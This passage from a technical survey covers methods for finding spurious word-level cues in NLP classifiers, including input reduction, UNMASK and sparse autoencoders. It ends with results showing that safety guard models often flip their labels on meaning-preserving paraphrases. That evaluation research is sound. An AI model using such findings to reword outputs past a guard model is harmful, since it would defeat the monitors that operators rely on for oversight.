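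The model may not be answering the question about Tesla because of "did". Feng and colleagues attribute the result to training, which never teaches a model to be unsure about nonsense, so its confidence can stay high when the input no longer supports any answer. Their search also often found several different remainders of the same minimum length, which makes it hard to argue that the model used any one of them. And the paragraph about Tesla was still there, so the model may have picked a passage that would suit many questions.

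The order in which words are removed can be more informative than the words that remain. Another paragraph said where two American football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, had practised. The question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", and the first word removed was "Broncos". Without it, nobody can tell which team the question is about, but the model gave the same answer and its confidence stayed at about 0.9. Test writers who look for misleading words could easily overlook a model's failure to use a necessary word, although leave-one-out would also have revealed it here.

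The importance scores were unstable. In a question about a company that had won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step, but deleting a single unimportant word made it the least important. A map that colours words by importance suggests that the model adds up their separate contributions. Feng and colleagues point out that this is misleading for models that combine words in other ways.

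They then trained the models to be as uncertain as possible about the reduced texts, while continuing to train them on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary examples hardly changed. For questions about a paragraph, the average length after reduction grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, and the Tesla question now shrank only to "spend Astor money on?". People's score on the reduced questions rose from 31.7 to 51.6. Training on randomly shortened texts did not have this benefit. So the earlier results of input reduction were at least partly due to overconfidence, which further training can reduce.

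Another result suggests that the remainders also reflect patterns in the data. When Feng and colleagues gave 150 of the reduced SNLI hypotheses to a second model with a different architecture, it made the same prediction 81.3 percent of the time. Since single words such as "nobody" indicate a label in SNLI, two models trained on it could well agree about one-word hypotheses. Feng and colleagues emphasize overconfidence more, and these results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

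They report similar behaviour for sentiment classifiers but give no figures. *Adapt or Get Left Behind* (2019) describes using input reduction to find the causes of errors in BERT models that judge the sentiment towards one aspect of a product or service. The method also works there only if the model's confidence is meaningful on inputs unlike its training texts.

### Rewriting a text through a frozen classifier

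Deletion can only shorten a text, but Pfeiffer and colleagues used a second network that could rewrite the text with any words from a vocabulary of 30,000. This network is an autoencoder, which turns a sentence into numbers and reproduces the sentence from them. Before the experiment, it reproduced 99 percent of the tokens correctly.

Pfeiffer and colleagues then fed the autoencoder's output into an already trained classifier, whose weights they froze. They used the error in the classifier's prediction to adjust the part of the autoencoder that writes the words. Over many examples, the rewrites drifted towards texts to which the classifier gave the correct label with higher probability. The gradient can't pass through the choice of a word, because a word is either chosen or not. They therefore gave the classifier definite words, but treated each choice as a smooth mixture of words when they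 calculated the adjustments.

They compared three classifiers on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The first averages the vectors of all the words, much like fastText. The second is a convolutional network, which applies filters to short stretches of text and keeps only the strongest response of each. The third is a recurrent network, which processes the sentence word by word and updates a memory as it goes. The table shows the percentage change in how often each kind of word occurred, from the originals to the rewrites.

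| Kind of word | Averaging | Convolutional | Recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiners | −38 | +32 | −29 |
| Prepositions | −62 | +12 | +12 |
| Nouns | +93 | −3 | +63 |
| Adjectives | +66 | −1 | +25 |
| Marker for an unknown word | +16 | −14 | +82 |

The rewrites for the averaging model replaced determiners and punctuation with sentiment words, often repeating the same one. For example, the ending "you want to hate it" became a string of "hate"s. The rewrite of the same sentence for the convolutional model contained phrases such as "in in the the edges".

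Pfeiffer and colleagues suggest that the architectures explain the difference. Suppose a text has four words, one with a value of 0.8 and three with 0. Their average is 0.2, and replacing the three neutral words with copies of the strong one raises it to 0.8. The maximum is 0.8 in both cases. Each neutral word therefore lowers an averaging model's confidence, while no amount of filler affects a model that keeps only the strongest responses.

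If the explanation is right, the convolutional model's rewrites contain more determiners because determiners make so little difference to its prediction, so the +32 doesn't mean the model relies on them. The averaging model's output does depend on how many determiners there are, even if each one is perfectly neutral.

The architecture explained less on a second task, in which the classifiers sorted sentences from medical abstracts by their role, such as methods or results. The convolutional model's rewrites again contained filler, but this time it was punctuation (+78) and the marker for unknown words (+68), while determiners fell by 15 percent. The averaging model's rewrites contained 29 percent fewer markers for unknown words, but no other kind of word changed by more than 9 percent, and determiners rose by only 2 percent. So the filler depends on the task, and an averaging model does not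 always lead to repetition.

The same setup can be used to search for words that flip a label. Pfeiffer and colleagues swapped the target labels, so that the autoencoder had to produce texts the classifier would get wrong, and penalized texts that strayed too far from the original. On SST-2, the recurrent model gave 98 percent of the rewrites the new label. Many of these rewrites had really changed the sentiment, as when "fails to bring as much to the table" became "manages to bring as much to the table".

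Other changes look more suspicious. The leading words in rewrites towards the positive label were "but", "come" and "it", whereas simple counts in the training data would have suggested "best", "love" and "fun". For the averaging model, one attempt to turn "invincible is a wonderful movie" into a negative review only added "however" at the end. Perhaps the model had learned a negative weight for "however" because the word tends to introduce a reservation. But Pfeiffer and colleagues don't give the model's output for this sentence, so "however" is only a candidate for an unexpected feature. To test it, one would have to add the word to a few hundred favourable reviews and compare the scores with and without it.

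This method can find words that never occurred in the original text, which deletion can't do. But its rewrites are often ungrammatical and mix real changes of sentiment with odd ones, so a person has to sort them. The method requires the classifier's gradients, and Pfeiffer and colleagues found the tuning extremely sensitive to its settings. They tested only small classifiers and no BERT-type models.

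### Adding up importance over a collection

A list of important words for one text shows little about how a model generally behaves, but researchers can compare thousands of such lists with the texts they came from. Beyer and Frassinelli (2025), in *Linguistic Features in German BERT*, did this for a German BERT model that sorted newspaper texts into eight topics. They cut 3,642 articles into 6,674 pieces of about 500 tokens, and the model reached an average F1 of 0.72.

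The researchers computed a SHAP value for each token, which is the average change in the model's output when that token is added to many different selections of the text's other tokens. From the correctly classified texts, they kept the 10 percent of tokens with the highest values. If the model did not rely on grammar, each part of speech, such as nouns or verbs, should make up the same share of these tokens as it does of all tokens in the articles on the same topic.

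Names were more common than expected in seven of the eight topics. Numbers stood out in politics, conflicts abroad, economy and crime. Noun phrases built around a determiner were overrepresented in the "miscellaneous" group but underrepresented in politics. In politics and conflicts abroad, nouns in the nominative case (typically subjects) were more common among the important words, and nouns in the accusative (typically objects) were less common, even though the two cases often look identical in German.

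Most surprisingly, 5,360 of the important words depended grammatically on a word that was also important, compared with about 1,392 expected if important words were scattered at random. Beyer and Frassinelli suggest that the model treats words in small grammatical clusters. Some of these pairs may have a simpler cause, since a first name and a surname depend on each other grammatically and are both likely to be important.

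No one had to name a suspect word, but the search was limited to the categories that linguists had marked in the collection, so it would not have found features such as formatting or text length. Beyer and Frassinelli also left out the misclassified texts, where a misleading feature would do the most harm. They acknowledge that all the results come from one model and one newspaper.

Automatic searches can find candidate patterns of wording directly. On MNLI, Ravuru and Srivastava's search found an overlap of more than two words between premise and hypothesis, which occurs in 88.5 percent of the training examples.

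### Searching inside the model

Recent work looks for features in the vectors that a model computes on the way to its prediction. A single number in such a vector usually responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder turns the vector into a much longer one in which only a few numbers are above zero, and then tries to rebuild the original from these few. A common version of its training minimises

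‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

where x is the original vector, x̂ the rebuilt one and h the long one. The second term is the sum of the sizes of the numbers in h, so a larger λ leaves fewer of them active. Because a sentence involves only a few of all possible concepts, each number in h, here called a unit, often comes to stand for one of them. *Position* (2025) defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. The training needs no labels and no list of suspects.

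Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied a sparse autoencoder to a BERT model that sorts news into world, sports, business and science. Each of the model's vectors has 768 numbers. The autoencoder had 6,144 units, of which only 8 could be active for any token. That is too many units to inspect by hand, so their tool ranks them by the model's predictions and errors on the texts that activate them. A user can find, for example, the units with the highest share of science articles that the model labelled as business.

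Some units were easy to name. One responded to sports statistics, one to hostages and another to two Nintendo consoles. Others were less consistent. A unit that responded most strongly to the space shuttle also responded weakly to "shuttled" in a text unrelated to space. Five doctoral students who worked on interpretability each explored the model for half an hour. They found the rankings helpful but wanted to see whole articles, since the snippets were often too short to explain why a unit was active. One said the quality of the autoencoder limited the tool.

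Kerrigan and colleagues also caution that the rankings are correlations. A unit for sports statistics is active in sports articles, which the model labels as sports, but the model might label them just as well without the unit.

A language model can name the features. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, fine-tuned Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google, to tell AI-written from human texts, and analysed its vectors at four depths. For each unit, they gave a Gemini model ten documents that activated it to different degrees and asked for a description of at most 20 words. They tested the description by having Gemini use it to predict how strongly 50 documents would activate the unit. They kept only units for which the rank correlation between predicted and actual activation was about 0.7 or higher, and trained a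 logistic regression on them. They repeated this with the original Gemma, before fine-tuning. The table gives F1 in percent on texts like those in training and on texts from a different test set.

| Classifier | Similar texts | Different texts |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar and style counts, including function words | 77.9 | 72.0 |
| Fine-tuned detector | 98.0 | 75.2 |
| Described units from the detector | 96.8 | 75.4 |
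| Described units from the original Gemma | 91.0 | 92.2 |

The third row nearly matches the detector, so the described units contain most of the information the detector needs. The detector may use them differently, though, because the logistic regression learns its own weights. The classifier in the last row does better on new texts, but it is a new classifier, so its units do little to explain why the fine-tuned one fails.

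The filter also discards every unit that Gemini can't describe well in 20 words, and a feature that nobody expected may be among them. For each unit, the method records only the highest value in the document, so it can miss differences in how often a function word appears. Function words usually predict a label through these differences. If a unit responds to "the", almost every document gets about the same value, whether "the" makes up 3 or 8 percent of its words.

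Dugan and colleagues object that LIME and SHAP list important tokens without explaining why they matter. A description such as "sports statistics" comes closer to an explanation, but producing it adds another step that can go wrong. According to Madsen and colleagues, more abstract explanations are generally easier to understand but may match the model's behaviour less closely. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) is one example of similar research on large language models used as classifiers.

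### Getting to know a model by its behaviour

People sometimes compare research on the inside of a model to neuroscience. The equivalent of psychology would be to work with the model for weeks, note its quirks and run small experiments on its inputs and outputs. For example, one might change one thing at a time in ordinary reviews and look for natural sentences that produce strange results. This requires patience and an interest in language more than mathematical skill, and it works for outsiders who can't see the model's weights. It can also help those who can, because the inside of a model is easier to investigate when one knows which behaviour needs explaining.

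The experts in the 2018 experiment worked in this way and did worse than the automatic search, but they had only a quarter of an hour per task, so the result is weak evidence of what someone could find in a month. A more lasting worry is that such knowledge may apply to only one model and become useless when that model is replaced. But the reduced hypotheses that produced the same prediction in two architectures suggest that some quirks carry over, at least between models trained on the same data.

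Models that work differently inside can also behave the same way in tests. *The limits of black box evaluations* argues this using two deliberately unrealistic hypothetical models, and concludes that such tests need explicit assumptions to support them. For a more realistic example, suppose one classifier uses the tense of a review and another uses only its adjectives. If every past-tense review we try is also a clear complaint, both classifiers call it negative, and we can't tell them apart. Someone who reports that a classifier ignores tense is therefore assuming that the sentences they tried were varied enough to reveal the difference.

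## How can one show that a model uses a feature, not only that the data contain it?

If a feature predicts the label in the training data, a model can use it, but a model with better evidence may ignore it. In SNLI, the hypothesis alone is often enough to predict the label. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, fine-tuned one RoBERTa model on hypotheses only and another on premise-hypothesis pairs. The first labelled 70 percent of the test pairs correctly and the second 91 percent.

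They then took 300 pairs that either the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, and rewrote each premise so that a different label became correct. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", the original premise put the girl in a green field, which made the pair a contradiction, and the new one put her on an ox in the Sahara. A model that ignored the premise would give both versions the same label. The RoBERTa trained on complete pairs gave the new label in about 73 percent of cases, but in only 42 percent of those where a neutral pair had become an entailment. It had therefore learned to use the premise, even though the hypothesis alone was often enough to predict the label.

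*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extends this kind of test to more tasks and datasets. Its results are less reassuring, because some models trained on complete inputs still rely on one part of them. Whether they do depends on the task and the data, so each model needs to be tested separately.

### Test pairs on which the cue misleads

One kind of test uses examples in which the suspected cue points to the wrong label. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built such a set, HANS, for natural language inference. They suspected that models treat a hypothesis as entailed whenever all its words occur in the premise. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not, although it contains the same words. The order of the nouns matters because of the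 function words "was" and "by".

HANS has 30,000 pairs generated from templates. The hypothesis follows from the premise in half of them, but its words always occur in the premise. Some hypotheses copy an unbroken stretch of the premise, as "The actor danced" does from "The doctor near the actor danced". Others copy a complete clause, as "The artist slept" does from "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

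McCoy and colleagues tested BERT and three older models, all trained on MNLI. The models nearly always chose entailment. On the pairs without entailment, their accuracy was below 10 percent in most cases, compared with 50 percent for guessing. MNLI contains little evidence against the word-overlap rule, since 2,158 of its training pairs support the rule and only 261 contradict it.

A low score on HANS, however, may come partly from unfamiliar grammar, not only from reliance on overlap. Joshi and colleagues point out that changing the label while keeping the overlap requires changing something else, and HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors". They also tested models on pairs from MNLI itself that had high overlap but no entailment. A large RoBERTa model got 93.6 percent of these right, compared with 56.2 percent of the corresponding HANS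 pairs. For BERT, the figures were 82.5 and 12.9 percent.

### From a pattern to an odds ratio

HANS also depends on someone first suspecting word overlap. UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava describe in a preprint from August 2026, automates both proposing such patterns and testing them. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, reads 5,000 MNLI training pairs in batches of 40, without their labels. It proposes surface patterns that recur but should not matter for the task, and writes each as a line of Python that returns true or false for any pair. For example, one line checks whether the hypothesis has more than 1.5 times as many words as the premise.

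GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether each pattern's code matched its description, and GPT-4o rewrote the code that failed. Removing near-duplicates left 172 patterns. The program ran them on all 5,000 pairs and counted how often each pattern occurred with each label.

The odds ratio summarises such counts. Ravuru and Srivastava report an odds ratio of 2.86 between "never" and contradiction, but their appendix lists the same figure for a broader pattern, which matches any hypothesis containing at least one of 21 negations, including "no", "not" and "didn't". The figure probably belongs to the broader pattern. The following counts are reconstructed from the rates they report, assuming 1,500 pairs divided evenly among the three labels.

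| | Contradiction | Other label |
|---|---|---|
| Negation in the hypothesis | 158 | 139 |
| No negation | 342 | 861 |

The odds of a contradiction are 158 to 139 (1.14) with a negation and 342 to 861 (0.40) without one. The odds ratio is therefore 2.86, where 1 would mean no link. This ratio compares odds, not probabilities, and the share of contradictions rises from 28 to 53 percent, which is less than double.

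Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a table at least this lopsided. It keeps the row and column totals fixed and treats the 297 pairs with a negation as a random draw from the 1,500. The probability that exactly a of them are contradictions is then

P(a) = C(500, a) · C(1000, 297 − a) / C(1500, 297)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. We should expect 99 contradictions, and the typical chance variation is about 7. A count of 158 is therefore far outside what chance would produce.

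With 172 patterns and three labels, there are 516 such tests. If no pattern had any link to a label, a 5 percent threshold would still let through about 26. UNMASK uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to control this. It sorts the m results from the smallest p-value to the largest and finds the last one for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k/m) · 0.05

The program accepts that result and all those before it, which keeps the expected share of false discoveries at or below 5 percent. It runs the tests on 70 percent of the pairs, then retests the patterns that pass on the remaining 30 percent. A pattern also needs an odds ratio of at least 1.5 in both parts. The program then groups patterns that tend to occur together, keeps the best of each group and returns the ten with the highest scores for strength, frequency and precision.

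None of these steps involves the classifier.

### From a correlation to an edit

The next step checks whether the classifier behaves as if it used the pattern. The informative pairs, like the 139 above, contain a negation but are not contradictions. If the model labels them contradictions more often than it does pairs without a negation, it may be relying on negation. All ten patterns passed this check for both BERT and RoBERTa. But pairs with a negation could also resemble contradictions in other ways, so the check shows only a correlation between the pattern and the model's errors.

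UNMASK edits the text to separate the pattern from everything that comes with it. GPT-4o rewrites a pair so that the pattern disappears but the correct label stays the same. The program runs the pattern's code on the result to confirm the removal. Qwen3-32B then labels the edited pair without access to the intended label, and the edit counts only if the two labels match. Otherwise GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again.

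An edit that tests whether a model misuses a word must keep the correct label the same. Joshi and colleagues use the hypothesis "The differential will not grow", which contradicts a premise about a differential that compounds over time. If we delete "not", a good model should change its prediction, so the change would not be evidence of misuse. We could instead write "The differential will shrink", which removes "not" but still contradicts the premise.

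For each edited pair, UNMASK computes the shift

Δp = p(label | edited pair) − p(label | original pair)

where the label is the one associated with the pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as used if the average shift is below −3 percentage points and a paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.01. The test statistic is the average shift divided by its standard error, s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the shifts and n the number of pairs.

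### What BERT and RoBERTa used

The table lists the ten MNLI patterns and each one's average shift, in percentage points, over three training runs. The shifts appear to be BERT's, because RoBERTa's were smaller than 3 points for three of the patterns.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Pairs | Shift | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
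| Over half of the shorter sentence's words shared | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | Both |
| Over 40% of all distinct words shared | Entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | Both |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
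| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

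The odds ratios predict the shifts poorly. The three overlap patterns have some of the lowest odds ratios and the largest shifts, while the pattern with the highest odds ratio failed the test. Its average shift, −7.4 points, is about as large as those of several confirmed patterns, but it failed because only 27 pairs had usable edits. Ravuru and Srivastava take that failure as evidence that BERT does not use the pattern. However, they calculate that a test of this size would detect an effect like the one they measured only 34 percent of the time, so the result does not settle whether BERT uses it.

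The difference between the two models is better supported, because both received the same edited pairs. For the pattern with "was" and "no", RoBERTa's test statistic in one run was −0.11, compared with −3.13 for BERT. For the other two patterns confirmed only on BERT, RoBERTa's statistics were −1.67 and −1.38. These two values are too close to zero to confirm reliance, but Ravuru and Srivastava's word "immune" is too strong for them.

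Averages can also hide large differences between pairs in how far the prediction shifts. In one BERT run, the 421 negation pairs gave a statistic of −5.75. If that run's average was close to −7.9 points, the standard deviation of the shifts was about 28 points, so some predictions must have shifted a lot.

Two patterns include function words that came up earlier, but they don't show whether BERT uses "was" or "but". An edit can make the pattern false by removing "no" from the hypothesis while leaving "was" in the premise. Replacing "was" with "is" would not count as a removal, because both words are on the list.

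It is also hard to tell how much each pattern contributes, because when several occur in one pair, GPT-4o tries to remove them all at once. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore describe each shift as an upper bound on what its pattern contributes. The bound holds only if the patterns removed together all push towards the same label.

### Toxic comments and the word "you"

They also applied UNMASK to CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or not. Annotators had marked which comments mention any of eight groups, such as Muslims or women. Classifiers trained on such data may learn to treat the mention of a group as a sign of toxicity.

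UNMASK again selected ten patterns. Here GPT-4o had to remove each pattern while keeping the comment toxic, and the edits confirmed all ten for both models. Seven of the patterns, such as racial terms or words for sexual orientation, concerned identity or related social issues. Removing them lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 to 52 points, far more than any shift on MNLI.

Another pattern was frequent use of "you", and the corresponding edits lowered the probability by 39.7 points for BERT and 40.1 for RoBERTa. This is the clearest evidence in the study that a transformer relies on a function word. The size of the effect is uncertain because the same edits could also remove insults or group names. In a stricter test on BERT, GPT-4o removed one pattern and left the others in place. The "you" pattern passed this test too, but a pattern for interjections did not.

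A person might also use "you" as a hint, since people often address insults directly to their target. But a toxic comment about a third person is just as toxic, so a good classifier should not depend heavily on the pronoun.

### Why the film reviews gave nothing

UNMASK found ten patterns in each of two collections of film reviews, IMDB and SST-2, but could not confirm that BERT used any of them. Only eight of the IMDB patterns and five of the SST-2 patterns occurred often enough to test. The average shifts were 0.67 points on IMDB and 0.26 on SST-2. This seems to conflict with two other results. Changing "is" to "was" changed the label a review classifier gave, and Liusie and colleagues found a stop-word signal in reviews.

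The conflict is smaller than it looks because the tests concerned different features. Nearly all of UNMASK's sentiment patterns were lists of content words, such as "superb" and "excellent" or "stupid" and "crap", and none tested tense. One SST-2 pattern contained function words, in phrases such as "not enough" and "too much", but it occurred in only 0.8 percent of the negative sentences.

UNMASK would probably have discarded tense even if GPT-4o had proposed it. The common word in the earlier information calculation occurs in half of all texts, and 55 percent of those texts are positive. Its odds ratio is (55/45) / (45/55) = 1.49, just below UNMASK's minimum of 1.5. The program also discards patterns that occur in more than 90 percent of the texts with a label, which excludes any check for "the" in long reviews. These filters make sense for finding strong shortcuts, but they remove the weak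 and very common signals that function words tend to carry.

The models also differ. The tense flip occurred in a fastText classifier, while BERT trained on full IMDB reviews did little better than chance on shuffled stop words. It would therefore not be surprising if such words had only a small average effect on full reviews.

Labels can also flip when the average shift is small. Suppose BERT's probability falls from 0.55 to 0.45 in 4 percent of reviews and stays the same in the rest. Then 4 percent of the labels flip, but the average shift is only −0.4 points, well short of the 3 points UNMASK requires. Probabilities also change little when a model is confident. If a review's score falls from +5 to +4.6, its probability falls only from 0.993 to 0.990, or 0.3 points. If BERT was very confident about most reviews, its scores could have changed noticeably despite the small shifts on IMDB and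 SST-2.

Ravuru and Srivastava instead explain that they expected no confirmed patterns because words such as "superb" express the sentiment the model is supposed to detect. But this should also apply to toxic comments, since insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, much as praise is part of what makes a review positive. Yet the pattern for words such as "idiot" and "stupid" produced the largest shift of all, −66.8 points.

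More probably, the edited reviews contained enough other evidence. To remove "terrible" and keep a review negative, GPT-4o has to leave or insert other negative wording, which BERT can use instead. In that case, the result shows that BERT doesn't depend on those particular words, but not that it ignores them. Both this explanation and the one about confidence are inferences that the published averages can't confirm. Replacing "is" with "was" in a few thousand reviews and recording BERT's scores would test the effect of tense directly, without a language model to make the edits.

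### What an edit can get wrong

An exact replacement changes only what we choose, whereas a language model asked to rewrite a sentence may change other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, studied this problem in reward models, which score answers as a stand-in for human preference. They added typos to film reviews that started with a vowel. When they had GPT-4o rewrite the reviews to start with a consonant, it also corrected the typos.

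One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 when it was rewritten so that it no longer started with a vowel. That change alone would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Reber and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to start with a vowel again, and it still scored −5.6. Unlike the original, both rewritten versions were free of typos, so the zero difference between their scores is a better estimate of the vowel's effect.

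For a text x that has the feature, the corrected estimate is

R(x″) − R(x′)

where R is the model's score, x′ is the version without the feature, and x″ is the version with the feature restored. Averaged over many texts, this is correct if the editor makes the same incidental changes in both directions and if those changes add the same amount to the score with or without the feature. The second condition is doubtful for models in which the effect of each word depends on the others.

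Reber and colleagues also measured how a review's length affects a transformer that classifies sentiment. They expected almost no effect. Simply comparing long and short reviews suggested a large effect when most of the long reviews in the sample were positive. Single and double rewriting both gave estimates near zero, but the single-rewrite estimate fell further below zero as length and sentiment became more strongly correlated in the sample.

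UNMASK compares each original with only one rewrite. Restoring the negation in an edited hypothesis and measuring again would help separate the effect of the negation from that of the rewriting. As another precaution, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, name in the prompt the other properties that must stay the same, but this works only for properties that someone has thought of. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that an edit cannot hold every other property fixed. The RoBERTa results are some evidence against an effect of rewriting, because if rewriting alone lowered a model's confidence, RoBERTa's should have fallen on the pairs with "was" and "no" too. BERT could still be more sensitive to awkward wording than RoBERTa.

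An edit may also fail to remove the feature it targets. In Ravuru and Srivastava's example, GPT-4o edits a hypothesis about temples in Nepal, replacing "neither" and "no one knows" with "cannot" and "is unknown". Their code counts this as removing negation because the list contains "can't" but not "cannot". If BERT treats "cannot" much like "not", the measured shift is too small. GPT-4o made this edit even though its instructions said not to switch to synonyms missing from the list.

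The opposite error is more worrying. If an edit weakens a contradiction until it is neutral, even a perfect model would assign a lower probability to contradiction. Suppose this happens in 10 percent of edits and the model's probability falls by 80 points each time. The average shift is then −8 points, about what Ravuru and Srivastava measured for negation.

A graduate-level reviewer found that 94 of 100 accepted edits kept the correct label, including 49 of 50 toxic-comment edits but only 45 of 50 on MNLI. The paper describes the five MNLI failures as borderline, for example a change from "never" to "rarely". A perfect model might shift by much less than 80 points on such pairs, so mistaken labels probably explain only part of the effect. But five audited edits per pattern are too few to show whether some patterns had many more errors than others. This makes the MNLI patterns with shifts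 of 7 or 8 points less secure than those for word overlap.

Some sentences can't lose a feature and still sound natural. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, a 2026 paper on correcting shortcuts at prediction time, lets its editor mark an edit as impossible. A separate model judges each rewrite, and a program rejects any that is shorter than 0.75 or longer than 1.30 times the original. These rules reduce the number of strange texts, but they restrict the conclusion to texts that are easy to edit. UNMASK's last MNLI pattern, with only 27 usable pairs, has the same limitation.

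UNMASK can also find only patterns that GPT-4o proposes and that one line of code can express. Ravuru and Srivastava say that it misses topic and style. When they repeated the search with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, it proposed nine of the ten original patterns. The list therefore does not depend on one model, but two language models could easily overlook the same patterns. Both models' training data may also have included descriptions of MNLI's negation and overlap biases, which would make finding these biases again less impressive.

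### Does removing the reliance help?

If a model relies on a misleading pattern, reducing that reliance should improve its accuracy where the pattern misleads. Ravuru and Srivastava also used their confirmed patterns to reduce reliance in this way. Their most successful method on MNLI reweights the training pairs as in product-of-experts training, but the second model receives only the patterns, not the hypothesis. A further weighting balances the combinations of pattern and label. The table gives accuracy on HANS in percent, averaged over three runs.

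| HANS pairs | BERT before | BERT after | RoBERTa before | RoBERTa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52.4 | 65.0 | 74.5 | 78.6 |
| No entailment, same words in a different arrangement | 9.5 | 55.5 | 80.5 | 90.2 |
| No entailment, hypothesis copies a stretch of the premise | 1.4 | 19.3 | 30.2 | 39.8 |
| No entailment, hypothesis copies a clause | 5.3 | 34.7 | 40.7 | 55.2 |

BERT's overall gain of 12.58 points comes almost entirely from pairs without entailment, as expected if the model now relies less on overlap. Its accuracy on MNLI fell by no more than 1.2 points. But BERT still scores well below 50 percent on two of the three kinds of pair, and its score on the first kind varied between runs with a standard deviation of 18.5 points.

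The gain is also only partly due to UNMASK's search. With a simpler version of the same training method, UNMASK's patterns raised BERT's HANS accuracy to 63.8 percent, while patterns from a plain count of single words raised it to 60.5 percent. The 60.5 percent figure comes from a single run, so the 3.3-point difference is uncertain.

For toxic comments, the usual measure is worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy in any of 16 overlapping groups of comments. There is one group for each combination of the eight identities and two labels. Ordinary BERT classified 92.6 percent of comments correctly overall but only 59.0 percent in its worst group.

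The best remedy here was last-layer retraining (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022, *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*). They assume that an ordinarily trained network has already learned useful features but gives them the wrong weights. They therefore keep the rest of the network fixed and train a new last layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group. With groups based on human annotations, this raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 55.6 to 70.1 percent.

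Ravuru and Srivastava instead formed the groups with their patterns. They matched the 70.1 percent without using the identity annotations, reaching 71.8 percent with BERT and 72.1 percent with RoBERTa. Part of the improvement again requires no elaborate search, since BERT reached 68.2 percent when they put single words linked to a label through the same statistical filter. Before filtering, the top ten single words were all insults and included no identity terms.

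A model that has become more accurate on its worst-performing group may still use the misleading feature. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found on medical data that last-layer re-training can improve worst-group accuracy while the model remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

Shifts can also shrink without a gain in accuracy. On MNLI, last-layer retraining reduced BERT's average shift after the removal of a pattern by 62 percent but did not improve its accuracy on HANS. Reweighting the training pairs reduced the shift less, by 52 percent on average, but did improve accuracy on HANS. One possible reason is that retraining the last layer made BERT worse in general, since it also lost 3.4 points on MNLI. A less confident model can show smaller shifts without having learned to use anything better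 than word overlap.

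## Do models in use in 2025 and 2026 still react to wording that people ignore?

Many chatbots now depend on two kinds of classifier. A guard model classifies text sent to or written by an AI system as safe or unsafe. A reward model scores answers, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. Both are usually fine-tuned language models, often with billions of parameters. These models still react to irrelevant wording, even though pretraining on more text made RoBERTa less likely to follow surface rules, but it is hard to say how strongly they react.

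### Guard models and paraphrased answers

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested three families of open guard models, in two sizes each. Each guard takes a user's prompt and a chatbot's answer and gives the answer a safety score from 0 to 1, where at least 0.5 means "safe". In one example, the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." scored 0.98, while another refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations.", scored 0.41 and was labeled "unsafe". The second refusal contains the word "unsafe", though, so a content word may have caused the difference.

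For the main test, a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, answered prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset for research on hate speech. The same model then rephrased each answer several times and judged which versions kept the meaning. Pinneri and Louizos call an answer confidently unsafe if its original wording scored at most 0.25, confidently safe if it scored at least 0.75, and ambiguous otherwise. An answer counts as flipped if at least one accepted paraphrase gets the opposite label. The table gives the percentage of flipped answers, with model sizes in billions of parameters (B).

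| Guard model | Confidently safe | Ambiguous | Confidently unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 0.25 | 83.33 | 50.00 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 0.80 | 76.92 | 75.00 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 0.06 | 23.55 | 60.00 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 0.77 | 48.58 | 35.71 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 0.58 | 50.00 | 38.90 |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 0.49 | 51.35 | 53.12 |

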